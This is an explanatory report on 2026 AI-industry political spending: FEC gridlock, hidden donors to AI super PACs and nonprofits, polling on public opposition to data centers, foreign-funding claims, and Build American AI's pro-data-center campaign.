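Under the three commissioners' reading, Think Big and American Mission would have broken the law only if Lantern and Summit Ridge did no real work of their own. The center suspects they did none, but the FEC would have to investigate to find out.

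### Too few commissioners to act

Even with all six seats filled, the FEC often can't agree to investigate, because no party may hold more than three seats and enforcement takes four votes. ABC News' *A new mystery firm enters Trump's orbit* reports that divisions among the commissioners blocked almost 30 investigations of Trump's campaign that the agency's lawyers had recommended.

The commission had no quorum during the midterms, and on Election Day it still had only two members, both Democrats. Its lawyers could accept complaints and recommend action, as Broussard explained, but nobody could approve an investigation. The complaint about the AI groups therefore could not have produced any names before people voted.

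By December 2026 the FEC had more than 300 enforcement cases waiting, and about a third were approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). The limit is less of a problem for this complaint because both companies were formed in October 2025.

The Senate was due to vote on December 7 on two Republican nominees to the FEC, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson. Trump had nominated them in February, but they had no committee hearing until after the election (Greenwood 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). Confirming both would give the FEC four members, so any enforcement action would need a unanimous vote. The three commissioners who took the narrow view in 2022 have all left, but one new member who shares it could stop the case.

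Without a functioning FEC, people who file complaints can also sue the agency and seek direct enforcement in court, NOTUS reported. Trey Trainor, a Republican commissioner who left in the fall of 2025, said there were close to 100 such cases by then. Lawsuits are slow, as the one over Trump's 2020 committees shows.

### Public First Action's unnamed donors

Leading the Future named the donors behind its federal election ads, but their names are easy to misread. The Campaign Legal Center's complaint and *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) both put the network's funding at over $125 million, but both seem to count the $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz's founders twice.

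One of its smaller gifts also came indirectly. Transformer reported that Perplexity, a government contractor barred from spending on elections, gave $100,000 through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI.

The rival Public First network looks less transparent. Public First Action, its 501(c)(4), gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC and $1 million to the Public First super PAC, according to the filings Koltai examined. If the group kept Anthropic's money out of elections, as the company requires, the whole $24.3 million came from people or companies that voters can't identify. In April, Transformer found no other AI nonprofit passing money to super PACs.

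The arrangement is probably legal. A nonprofit must register and report to the FEC as a political committee if elections are its main purpose, but $24.3 million is about 30 percent of the $80 million Public First Action said it had raised by the end of June. The true share could be higher, because the $80 million is the group's own figure and some of its other ads praise candidates without asking people to vote for them.

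Even a nonprofit that should have registered with the FEC may face no penalty. In May 2020, the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint about Big Tent Project Fund, which had not registered. The FEC found reason to believe in 2021 that the group should have, according to the letter that closed the case nearly five years after the complaint (FEC, 2025). The FEC's *MUR #7735* records the commissioners' 5–0 vote to take no further action.

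Build American AI, a nonprofit on Leading the Future's side, is just as secretive about its donors. Transformer considers this less serious because the group isn't the network's main tool for influencing elections. That distinction is fair for ads about candidates, but it doesn't help the public find out who paid for the campaign to defend data centers.

None of the center's three shell-company complaints concerned Public First. On the available evidence, Public First hid more of its election donors than Leading the Future did, but fewer of its vendors.

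### What the reformers want

The Campaign Legal Center argues in its September study that a very small group of AI companies, executives and investors is drowning out everyone else in the debate over how to regulate AI. It says the industry first gave heavily to Trump's inauguration and other causes close to the new administration, got "returns" through influence over policy, and then turned to Congress. This sequence doesn't prove that the gifts changed anyone's mind, since donors also give to politicians who already agree with them.

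The study calls for better disclosure, stricter and better-enforced rules to keep outside spending independent of candidates and parties, and an end to the legal framework that allows unlimited spending. Ending that framework would require a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court ruling that overturns *Citizens United*.

Congress could change the disclosure rules much sooner. The Brennan Center supports the Disclose Act, which would make all groups that spend on federal campaigns name their major donors, and the Honest Ads Act, which would extend campaign finance rules to online political ads. Issue One's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* (2026) also calls for disclosing donors' names before Election Day. Earlier disclosure would have mattered in New York, where voters learned of Dario Amodei's $1 million donation three weeks after the primary. Build American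 AI could probably still keep its donors secret if it ran only ads about data centers and never mentioned a candidate.

### The case for privacy and free speech

Opponents of disclosure can cite serious precedent. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the group's membership lists, because members whose names had come out had lost jobs and faced threats. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down a California rule that required charities to report their major donors to the state. People may stop supporting an unpopular cause if their names will appear in a public database. An engineer at an AI company, for example, has an obvious reason to worry about being named as a donor to a group that the company's president opposes.

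The same argument applies to vendors. If the center is right that consultants hid because they feared a backlash, naming them could make it harder for an unpopular group to hire anyone to make its ads.

In *Citizens United*, however, the justices voted eight to one to uphold disclosure of election spending. They left room for exemptions where donors can show a reasonable probability of threats, harassment or reprisals. Bills aimed at major donors would also not affect most small donors. Someone who can give a super PAC millions through a nonprofit is rarely as vulnerable as an NAACP member was in 1950s Alabama, and has far more influence over who gets elected.

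The free speech case against spending limits is stronger. Reaching voters in a large district costs money, so a cap on spending also limits how many people a speaker can reach. Without unlimited donations, Leading the Future could not have spent $8 million against Bores, and neither could the groups on the other side of the AI debate have spent even more in response. Limits might also leave officeholders, who are already well known, with less to fear from challengers. The center would reply that the fight was not a broad public debate, because both sides relied heavily on a few people with money in the AI industry.

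Congress already requires political committees to name those they pay, so privacy and free speech are weak arguments for letting super PACs hide the companies they pay. The center's 2021 petition asks the FEC to make committees name more of their subcontractors too. The commission could adopt that change with four votes, without a new law or Supreme Court ruling.

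## What did Americans think of data centers in the autumn of 2026?

On August 31, when Build American AI launched its campaign to defend data centers, most Americans opposed having a new one near them, and opposition had grown quickly since the winter. National polls from March onward worded the question in different ways, but in each, only between 14 percent and about a quarter of people wanted a data center in their area.

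### How many people opposed one nearby

The best-known figure comes from Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, which reports that 71 percent of adults opposed building data centers for AI in their local area, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed. The survey ran from March 2 to 18. Gallup copied the wording from its question about nuclear power plants. In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a local nuclear plant, and that opposition has never gone above 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001.

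The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) gives a lower figure from a later date. Of the 1,320 adult citizens surveyed between June 16 and July 19, 61 percent opposed new data centers in their area and 14 percent supported them, with a margin of error of 3.5 points.

Annenberg found that opposition rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in the summer, when it asked the same question again. Gallup's 71 percent dates from about the time of Annenberg's first survey, so the gap between 71 and 61 percent doesn't show that opposition fell. The pollsters' different answer choices probably explain much of the difference. A quarter of Annenberg's summer respondents said they neither supported nor opposed local data centers, while nearly everyone in Gallup's survey took a side.

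The lowest figures for opposition come from Public First, a consulting firm that is separate from the AI political network of the same name. In its July poll for Politico, 41 percent opposed having a data center within three miles of their home, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026). Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reported in September on a survey that Public First ran with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. Data centers were the least favored of ten kinds of local development in that survey, behind power plants and shopping malls.

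In August, NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) gave a higher figure in its headline. The figure probably came from a mid-August poll for the research service Heatmap Pro, which TechRadar (2026) reported as showing 75 percent opposed. That poll covered registered voters, not all Americans. TechRadar also cites a Decision Desk poll with 69 percent opposed.

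Two June polls fall in between. The *Data Center Opinion Project*, from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, found 65 percent opposed, and an Economist/YouGov poll cited in Draeger (2026), *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, found 60 percent opposed.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Respondents | Where | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | Adults | Local area | 71% | About a quarter |
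| Economist/YouGov | June | Adults | Their community | 60% | 24% |
| University of Virginia's National Security Institute | June | More than 3,200 adults | Local community | 65% | Under 20% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | Their area | 61% | 14% |
| Politico/Public First | July | Adults | Within three miles of home | 41% | 24% |
| Heatmap Pro | Mid-August | 2,045 registered voters | Near their community | 75% | 4% strongly |
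| ITIF/Public First | September | Adults | Their community | 46% | 26% |

### How the question changes the answer

Ohio is the best place to compare question wordings, because two universities polled there within six weeks of each other. Bowling Green State University's *BGSU Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,000 likely voters from September 1 to 10, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Ohio Northern University and SurveyUSA polled 1,650 adults from October 8 to 13, with a margin of 2.9 points, according to The VW Independent's *ONU poll addresses data center expansion* (2026).

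| What pollsters asked Ohioans about | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Building data centers in their local community | Bowling Green, September | 75% opposed |
| Building them in Ohio | Bowling Green, September | 63% opposed |
| Building them in Ohio | Ohio Northern, October | 55% opposed, 22% in favor |
| Building them in the United States | Bowling Green, September | 55% opposed |
| A temporary ban until more is known | Bowling Green, September | 78% in favor |
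| A permanent ban on new ones above 25 megawatts | Ohio Northern, October | 57% in favor, 22% against |
| Tax breaks for them | Ohio Northern, October | 65% opposed, 15% in favor |

Opposition was 20 points higher for the respondent's own community than for the country as a whole. *Survey of 1000 Ohio Registered Voters, April 2026 Toplines* (Alexander, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in April, when Ohioans split evenly, 42 percent to 42, on building data centers in the United States. So in the spring a fair number of people accepted data centers as long as they were built somewhere else, but by September a majority opposed them everywhere. In Pennsylvania, six in ten likely voters also did not want the country to build AI data centers, according to an August poll by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), The New York Times and Siena University.

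A pause is easier to support than a permanent ban. Support among Ohioans for a temporary ban rose from 71 percent in the April survey, the figure news reports often cite, to 78 percent by September. The question described a ban "until more information can be gathered about their effects," which even someone with no objection to data centers might accept. Wanting more information was reasonable, since only 26 percent of respondents in April had heard or read a lot about data centers. Support was 21 points lower when Ohio Northern asked about a state constitutional amendment with no end date. VanderHart (2026) reported in *Oregonians are extremely skeptical of data centers, new polling suggests* that two-thirds of Oregon voters supported a temporary block on new AI data centers.

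Tax breaks for data centers were less popular than the data centers. In Ohio Northern's poll, opposition to tax breaks was 10 points higher than opposition to construction. Even among strong Republicans, the group most supportive of the breaks, 53 percent opposed them. Nearly 75 percent of Oregon voters also opposed such breaks.

Most voters in one poll favored caution about data centers, even though the poll mentioned their economic benefits. In the June poll of registered voters by Noble Predictive Insights, 62 percent said local governments should be cautious because data centers can strain electricity, water and land, according to The Center Square's *Local governments should be cautious about data center approvals*. Another 24 percent said governments should encourage data centers because they create jobs, bring in taxes and support the digital economy. Some of those who favored caution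 may well have approved of a data center on good terms.

The best result for the industry comes from the Rainey Center, a policy group. Its pollsters told voters that modern data centers recycle water much as car washes do, and that many reuse the same water for up to ten years. After hearing this, 37 percent became more supportive and 6 percent became less so. The group calls education "the most powerful tool" for changing opinion. The Data Center Coalition, an industry association, drew a similar conclusion from the polls, telling Pluribus News that it needed to do more to inform the public.

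The water test shows that some people are open to persuasion, but it probably overstates how many a campaign could win over. Respondents heard the favorable statement without a rebuttal. Those who became "more supportive" may still oppose data centers, or may have favored them from the start.

In October 2025, Ohio Northern asked half of its respondents about "data centers" and the other half about "AI centers," and the two groups reacted differently, according to WKTN's *ONU ICAPP Research Finds Ohioans React Differently* (2025). This is another reason not to compare Gallup's question, which mentioned AI, too closely with questions that didn't.

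### Who objected, and why

Majorities of both parties opposed a local data center, with Democrats more opposed than Republicans. In Annenberg's survey, 69 percent of Democrats, 54 percent of Republicans and 53 percent of independents were against one. Gallup also found majorities opposed in every party group. The gap between the parties was wider for strong opposition, at 56 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans.

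Charles Franklin, who directs the Marquette Law School poll in Wisconsin, told Pluribus News in June that "data centers don't have a partisan friend." That fairly describes opinion on local projects, but Republicans were much friendlier than Democrats to the national buildout. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports that in April about half of Republican voters supported building data centers nationally, compared with under a quarter of Democrats. More than half of the same Republicans opposed building them locally. Politico's July poll, by contrast, showed a partisan gap on local projects. Only 33 percent of Trump's 2024 voters opposed a data center within three miles of home, compared with 53 percent of Kamala Harris's.

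Opposition was highest in the Midwest (76 percent) and the South (75 percent), according to Gallup, and lower in the East (68 percent) and the West (63 percent). Annenberg found that adults under 30 were the most opposed, at 70 percent, and those 65 and older the least, at 57 percent, but Gallup found no meaningful difference by age.

People who use AI a lot are more optimistic about it than nonusers, but they are almost as likely to oppose a data center nearby. In Annenberg's survey, 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. But 60 percent of heavy users opposed local data centers, compared with 64 percent of nonusers. Wider use of chatbots may therefore do little to reduce opposition.

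In April, Gallup asked people to explain their views in their own words. Half of opponents mentioned the resources data centers use, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. Another 16 percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned the quality of local life, such as traffic or better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned economic harm, including higher utility bills. Among supporters, 55 percent mentioned jobs and 13 percent mentioned tax revenue.

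Most people expect data centers to raise their bills, but concerns about quality of life may do more to turn them against a project. In Ohio Northern's October poll, 79 percent thought data centers would push up local water and electricity costs. A November 2025 YouGov survey, designed by Stephen Ansolabehere and described by Harvard's Salata Institute, tested several concerns together. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reported that worries about quality of life counted about twice as much as electricity prices in explaining whether people supported a data center.

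Gallup's figures suggest the same thing. People who worried about the cost and supply of energy were only 8 points more likely to oppose data centers than people who didn't. The difference was 26 points for worries about the environment. So a promise to protect ratepayers would leave many objections unanswered, whether or not the fears about bills are justified.

Only 8 percent of opponents live near a data center, according to an advisory firm's report that Fortune (2026) covered in June. Many more people live near a proposed site. In the April survey of Ohio, 36 percent of respondents knew of a plan to build a data center in or near their community.

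### How quickly opinion turned

Where pollsters repeated a question, the answers moved against data centers each time.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed to new ones in their area (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 49%, February–March 2026 | 61%, June–July 2026 |
| Opposed to one within three miles of home (Politico/Public First) | 28%, January 2026 | 41%, July 2026 |
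| Strongly in favor of one in their area (Heatmap Pro) | 13%, 2025 | 4%, August 2026 |
| Ohio voters opposed to one in their community (Bowling Green State University) | 62%, April 2026 | 75%, September 2026 |
| Ohio voters in favor of a temporary ban (Bowling Green State University) | 71%, April 2026 | 78%, September 2026 |
| Republican-leaning voters in favor of building nationally (Change Research) | 56%, December 2025 | 47–52%, April 2026 |

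The Ohio polls sampled registered voters in April and likely voters in September, which could account for part of the rise. The 7-point increase in support for a ban is only slightly larger than the two polls' combined margin of error of about 5.5 points. The 13-point rise in local opposition is harder to attribute to sampling, and Annenberg found a very similar change nationally.

As recently as November 2025, more Americans supported a data center in their area than opposed one, by 40 to 32 percent in Ansolabehere's survey of 1,000 people. Respondents liked data centers less than car factories and warehouses but much more than petrochemical plants. Ohio Northern University (2025) described Ohioans' views in October 2025 as "mixed."

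Opinion of data centers changed between March and July 2026 while opinion of AI hardly moved, so a general turn against AI did not cause the change, at least in those months. Annenberg's respondents were no more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country in July than in March, and the share who wanted more regulation stayed at about two-thirds. Franklin called the backlash against data centers the fastest development in Wisconsin polling in his 15 years of running the Marquette poll.

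### Did people vote on it?

Data centers were very unpopular in the fall, but few polls suggest that they were most voters' main concern. A Bowling Green poll of 1,000 likely Ohio voters, taken from September 29 to October 9, measured the popularity of many politicians, professions and institutions. Data centers came last, with unfavorable views exceeding favorable ones by 45 points, compared with 36 points for billionaires. When asked to pick the three issues that concerned them most, the same voters most often chose the economy (39 percent), inflation (30 percent), government corruption (28 percent) and health care (28 percent).

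These lists can understate concern about a newer issue. The university's April list did not include data centers, so anyone who cared most about them had to choose "Other," the answer 6 percent gave. Voters may also have been thinking about data centers when they chose inflation, since so many expected higher bills. Still, the result is similar to Blue Rose Research's finding that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues.

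Candidates paid more attention to data centers than these rankings suggest. Gearino (2026) reported in *‘Pitchfork Populism’ Over Data Centers Rattles Ohio’s U.S. Senate Race* that Ohio candidates had paid little attention to data centers in 2025, but that by October 2026 they were a major issue in the state's Senate race. Robert Alexander, who helps direct the Bowling Green poll, said public opinion had changed most politicians' public positions. When a large majority agrees on an issue and many feel strongly about it, a candidate gains little by taking the other side, even if only a few people would switch their vote over it.

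None of these polls shows how many people actually switched. Local ballot measures are a more direct test because voters judge only the data center. At least 14 Ohio municipalities passed bans or other restrictions on November 3, according to *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026).

### The organized opposition

Many opponents organized or protested. In Ohio, volunteers for a group called Conserve Ohio collected signatures for a constitutional ban on large data centers. News From The States reported that one volunteer, a 27-year-old with a degree in environmental policy, joined after a data center came to her hometown of Perkins Township without notice. By mid-September, Ohio had 125 local moratoriums in force. At an August rally in Philadelphia, a protester told WHYY that she was worried about surveillance as well as water, climate change and electricity costs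 (*Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says*, 2026).

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), the most widely quoted measure of what these campaigns achieved, counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, with groups in 49 states.

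The campaigns also seem to have spread to smaller projects. S&P Global reported that Data Center Watch had counted only 20 delayed or canceled projects in the second quarter of 2025, but that they were worth an estimated $100 billion. The average later fell from about $5 billion a project to less than $2 billion.

The $130 billion includes delayed projects that developers may still build, and abandoned projects can reappear in other counties, so the figure doesn't measure how much spending opponents prevented. For comparison, the largest US technology companies planned $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, most of it for data centers, although the cost of a single project can be spread over several years.

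Data Center Watch also has a commercial interest in the subject. It belongs to 10a Labs, a company that advises clients on political risks to data centers, and sells the full report behind the summary. The count may still be accurate, but outsiders need the paid version to check which projects it includes.

### Did foreign money create the opposition?

Some officials and investors suggested that foreign money was behind some of the protests. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in May that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money." The fund manager Gavin Baker said on the podcast All-In that it was starting to look as if the Chinese Communist Party might be funding a campaign, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026).

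There is some evidence of foreign activity online. OpenAI published a report on a cluster of accounts from China that had spread messages against data centers, according to WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*. The accounts are still evidence even though OpenAI needs data centers and benefits if people distrust their opponents. AI industry groups had also collected examples of posts from abroad, including some from an account based in South Asia, but they admitted in Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) that they could not say precisely how many came from China or its proxies. Experts told WIRED that any foreign interference was probably adding to existing tensions.

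Foreign donors have also given money to American groups that oppose data centers. The Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show* (2026) reports that the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss contributed nearly $14 million to four groups that signed a letter calling for a national moratorium. Indivisible Project received $7.5 million, Americans for Financial Reform $4.4 million, the Sierra Club $2.1 million and Greenpeace USA $50,000. (Americans for Financial Reform also published Duong's study of AI and crypto money.)

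All four groups did receive the gifts, but they work on many other issues, and the totals don't show that any of the money paid for work on data centers. Groups that receive such grants typically spend only a fraction of their resources on data centers, according to Reader Supported News' *Amid Data Center Protests*. The article also examined investor Kevin O'Leary's claim that a foreign-financed fund of "hundreds of millions of dollars" was linked to opposition in Utah. His firm offered a website as support, but the tax filings cited there showed foreign-linked gifts in the tens of thousands of dollars.

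Reports alleging a foreign conspiracy generally offered no direct evidence that one was driving public opinion. Opposition also rose significantly among both Democrats and Republicans between the two Annenberg surveys, which counts against the theory because most Republicans are unlikely to take their views from Greenpeace or Indivisible. Elena Schlossberg, an activist in Northern Virginia, told Axios she knew the opposition was organic because people all over the country were asking her for help.

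Burgum's complaint about dark money could apply to the industry's side as well, since Build American AI keeps most of its own donors secret.

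## What did Build American AI's data center campaign consist of?

Build American AI spent most of its first year campaigning for a national AI law. It grew out of Leading the Future in October 2025 as a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that would run issue ads, while the super PACs handled candidates. At the launch, Leading the Future's heads, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, told Axios they would "expose and challenge the misinformation" of groups they accused of undermining the country's ability to lead.

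Nathan Leamer, the executive director, used to be vice president of public affairs at Targeted Victory, the Republican firm that Moffatt founded. Moore reported that a construction trade group paid Leamer's own consulting firm more than $150,000 in 2024, before Build American AI existed. Nothing suggests that the payment was related to data centers, though builders have an interest in them.

### A list of supporters bought with ads

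The group began its first large campaign on November 24, 2025, with a $10 million budget, to get Congress to override state AI laws. Leamer said there was "broad public demand for congressional action," according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025), a copy of a CNBC report.

Build American AI collected names to demonstrate that demand. By early 2026 it advertised a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, and Leading the Future's heads later put the number close to a million. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* examined Google's and Meta's records of political ads and found that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on ads asking people to sign up. People had viewed those ads 10 to 12 million times by the beginning of March.

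If the ads produced the first half-million names, each name cost a little over a dollar, and the whole list cost about as much as the $500,000 Leading the Future reported giving the group in 2025.

The ads asked people to enter their contact details to help the American AI industry "beat China" and to "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home." Some could have appealed to people who wanted stricter rules. One said "Congress must act now," and another called for a national standard without explaining what it would require. The group's template for letters to lawmakers stated the aim more clearly: "let's clear away unnecessary regulations."

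Transformer thought plenty of the people on the list were real, so Brad Carson of the rival Public First Action went too far when he called it "vaporware," a term for software that a company advertises but never delivers. Paying for ads to find supporters is also normal in American politics. But filling in a web form takes much less effort than collecting signatures against data centers, as volunteers were doing in Ohio, and we don't know how many people on the list did anything more.

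Such a list can still be useful. Coinbase, the crypto exchange, created a nonprofit called Stand With Crypto, which gave candidates letter grades, set up local chapters and took supporters to the Capitol at least four times. Transformer argues that this made crypto policy look like a concern of ordinary voters, not just a few executives, even though crypto voters were never a significant bloc. Build American AI seemed to be copying the method.

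A campaign linked to Build American AI also paid influencers to promote American AI and to warn that China's progress threatened jobs, privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which relies on reporting by WIRED.

After the election, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to share articles that mostly favored the AI industry. Most of their posts showed no sign of payment. One post was labeled as an ad and named Build American AI, which links the group to that post but not to the other campaigns.

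### The August 31 announcement

Republicans had been asking the AI industry for help with data centers before Build American AI began its campaign. On August 19, Axios' *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies* (2026) reported on a party memo that called data centers "a sleeper issue for the entire election cycle." Republicans wanted the companies to do whatever it took to calm the public, and large technology companies were rushing to prepare media campaigns.

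Build American AI announced its own campaign twelve days later. It may have been planning it well before the memo came out. According to Axios, which saw the announcement first, the main points were these:

- The group had about $50 million on hand and planned to spend "millions of dollars" in battleground states. It did not give a more exact budget.
- It would start in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.
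- The money would pay for advertising, grassroots organizing, research, public education and "earned media," which means getting journalists to cover a message.
- The campaign would expand to more states as legislatures prepared bills for their 2027 sessions.
- A new super PAC, Building the Future, would support state and federal candidates who agreed with the group and oppose those who did not. For the time being, though, the group would concentrate on issues and not on particular races.

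The group wanted enough new infrastructure for the United States to stay ahead in AI, with safeguards for residents and the environment. It also promised to support leaders whose policies made sure new data centers and power plants "benefit communities first."

The group had $50 million in the bank, which many people mistook for a pledge to spend that much on ads. Part of the confusion came from Axios' *Let data reign*, which described the group as "ready to unload a $50 million war chest" in defense of data centers. Moore's article correctly said the $50 million was "in the bank," but the summary above it described the money as "for pro-data-center campaigns." On September 9, *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) said the group was spending "tens of millions of dollars," also more than it had announced.

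Build American AI was free to spend the whole balance on data centers, but it was still running ads for a national AI law and needed money for the 2027 sessions. Advertising was also only one of five uses it listed for the "millions."

The difference matters when comparing the campaign with its opponents' spending. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) cites an NPR analysis of data from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact, which found that candidates and outside groups spent more than $45 million between January and August on ads mentioning data centers in races for governor, the House and the Senate. Most of that advertising was critical. An extra $50 million of favorable ads in nine weeks would have exceeded the spending on critical ads over those eight months. A few million dollars would have been far less, although it would have gone further in three states than across the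 country.

### Why Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin?

All three states had important statewide elections in which data centers were already an issue, and companies were planning to build there.

In Kansas, where developers had many projects planned, a possible moratorium came up in both parties' primaries for governor, Moore reported. Ohio had a close Senate race between the Republican Jon Husted and the Democrat Sherrod Brown. Amazon, Google and Meta had projects in the state, and OpenAI was planning a very large data center in central Ohio. In Wisconsin, where data centers dominated much of the race for governor, OpenAI also planned a $15 billion site in Port Washington.

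The Republican memo had singled out Ohio. According to MPR News, it warned the technology industry that politicians across the country would become wary of data centers if Husted lost. Brown's supporters had spent millions on ads calling Husted "the face of data centers," and Husted was running no ads in reply. A nonprofit could defend data centers in Ohio without linking them to Husted.

About $32 million of the $45 million in NPR's count went to races for governor. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told NPR that the federal government "doesn't really play a role" in permitting new data centers, while governors were under a lot of pressure to slow them down. A group that wanted more data centers therefore had another good reason to try to influence governors and legislators, and to plan for 2027, when the winners would be writing laws.

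The network had already backed some of these politicians, and not all of them were defending data centers. Leading the Future had supported two Republican nominees for governor, Ty Masterson in Kansas and Byron Donalds in Florida. MPR News reports that a PAC supporting Donalds paid more than $2.5 million to air an ad in which he promised to protect families from data centers that "jack up utility rates." Similar ads supported Masterson.

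These ads are compatible with Build American AI's stated goal of construction on terms that protect residents. They also suggest that even friendly candidates saw no benefit in praising data centers.

### Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models

Build American AI named three states with quite different approaches as examples of how to handle data centers. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had been enthusiastic about data centers. Georgia exempted them from some taxes. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had recently criticized them harshly, told companies to pay for their own infrastructure, and paused new grid approvals until an audit was done.

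Governor Abbott had just paused some data centers, but the group told Axios that he had struck the right balance by making companies pay for what they consume. Unlike a moratorium, a rule about costs lets a company build if it pays. For a large company in a hurry to open a site, paying for a power line may be much better than waiting a year.

There was also a political reason for this position. An anonymous Republican operative told NPR that the most popular answer the party had found was that data centers could be acceptable "as long as they pay for their own energy." That answer doesn't address noise, lost farmland or the other local complaints that seem to matter more to opponents than electricity prices.

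Georgia was an awkward example to use in Ohio. Its race for governor had attracted more advertising about data centers than any other contest in the country, $12.8 million across nine ads. Six of the nine attacked Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones, partly by linking him to data centers. He lost the Republican runoff in June. Tax exemptions like Georgia's were also less popular in Ohio than the data centers themselves, so the example was unlikely to win over many people there.

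### What ran in September and October

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the campaign took place, because ads that praise data centers without naming a candidate don't appear in FEC reports. NPR's count would not have included them either, since it covered ads in particular races and stopped at the end of August.

The fullest description of the group's material comes from Ecarma, who reviewed its social media posts and Meta ad library entries on September 9. Ecarma reported that the group had concentrated its latest round of ads in Wisconsin, Kansas and Ohio, as it had promised.

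Many of the ads Ecarma found were still about a national AI law. They asked people to sign a letter to Congress demanding a "comprehensive national AI plan," including investment in the electricity grid and chipmaking. One August ad warned that when rules vary by state, "innovation grinds to a halt." Some ads had flags and the line "America must lead the AI race." Others criticized Wall Street elitism and promised "a more inclusive economy," next to stock photos of young Black professionals. The group was evidently trying different appeals on conservative and liberal audiences, as Leading the Future did with its two super PACs.

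Build American AI argued for data centers more directly in its posts on X. "Data centers are not evil," it wrote in one, adding that they provide jobs and services, and that they power the technology people were using to read the post. In another, it defended construction workers and said "their jobs are not temporary," which Ecarma disputes. It also suggested that critics were "betting against America."

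Some posts blamed foreign adversaries for what the group called "data center panic." The group wrote that "China-aligned networks" had helped fuel campaigns that stalled $23.6 billion of projects in 14 states. Ecarma calls the report behind this figure dubious. Even if the figure is right, it is less than a fifth of the $130 billion in blocked or delayed projects that Data Center Watch counted in the first three months of 2026.

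Most of these posts came before the campaign. X gives each post an ID based on when it was published, and the IDs of the posts Ecarma links to date them between late May and mid-August. They therefore show how the group was already defending data centers, not how it used the new money.

The ads and posts that Ecarma describes also don't fit well with Axios's contrast between Trump and the industry. Trump had told communities that refusing data centers would leave them "backwards and poor," while Axios thought the industry's campaign was much more disciplined and tried to persuade skeptics instead of browbeating them. The August 31 announcement does read that way. But accusing opponents of betting against the country, or of falling for Chinese propaganda, is not much gentler than what Trump wrote. If the group dropped this language after August, that was a real change of message, but these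 ads and posts don't show whether it did.

Building the Future was the clearest sign of new activity in the fall. It is a super PAC that reports its federal spending to the FEC, though Axios had called it "a 527." It began buying ads in mid-October, about six weeks after Build American AI had said it was focusing on issues and not on races. By December 1, Transformer's campaign finance tracker listed $2.51 million in ads.

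That is a significant amount for the last three weeks of a campaign, but it is only about 5 percent of the $50 million Build American AI had at the end of August. We don't know whether it came from that $50 million, because the super PAC's fundraising figures stop before the ads began. If it did, the original donors would stay anonymous, as they do for the money Public First Action gave its super PACs.

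By the end of October, Sledge reported, AI super PACs in general were changing tactics because of the backlash from both parties.

### The Data Center Coalition's local groups

Build American AI came late to this kind of advertising. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's largest trade association, founded a group called Virginia Connects in June 2024. It later renamed it America Connects and expanded it to eight states, under local names such as Texas Connects and Connected Georgia.

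The same people run the trade association and its offshoot, though the names could suggest groups of local residents. According to NC Newsline, the only three people in America Connects' corporate filing in Virginia are Josh Levi, Allison Gilmore and Kevin Hughes. Levi is the coalition's president, Gilmore is its chief operating officer, and Hughes is its board treasurer. The coalition's members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

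North Carolina Connects spent $367,272 on a campaign that had been running for about a month when NC Newsline examined it. The group bought 747 ad spots, including 189 on Fox News and 90 on Spectrum News in Raleigh, and put up billboards. The commercials showed neighborhoods, electrical workers and happy families while a woman talked about the benefits of data centers. One described the state's data centers as "committed to paying their costs so North Carolina families don't."

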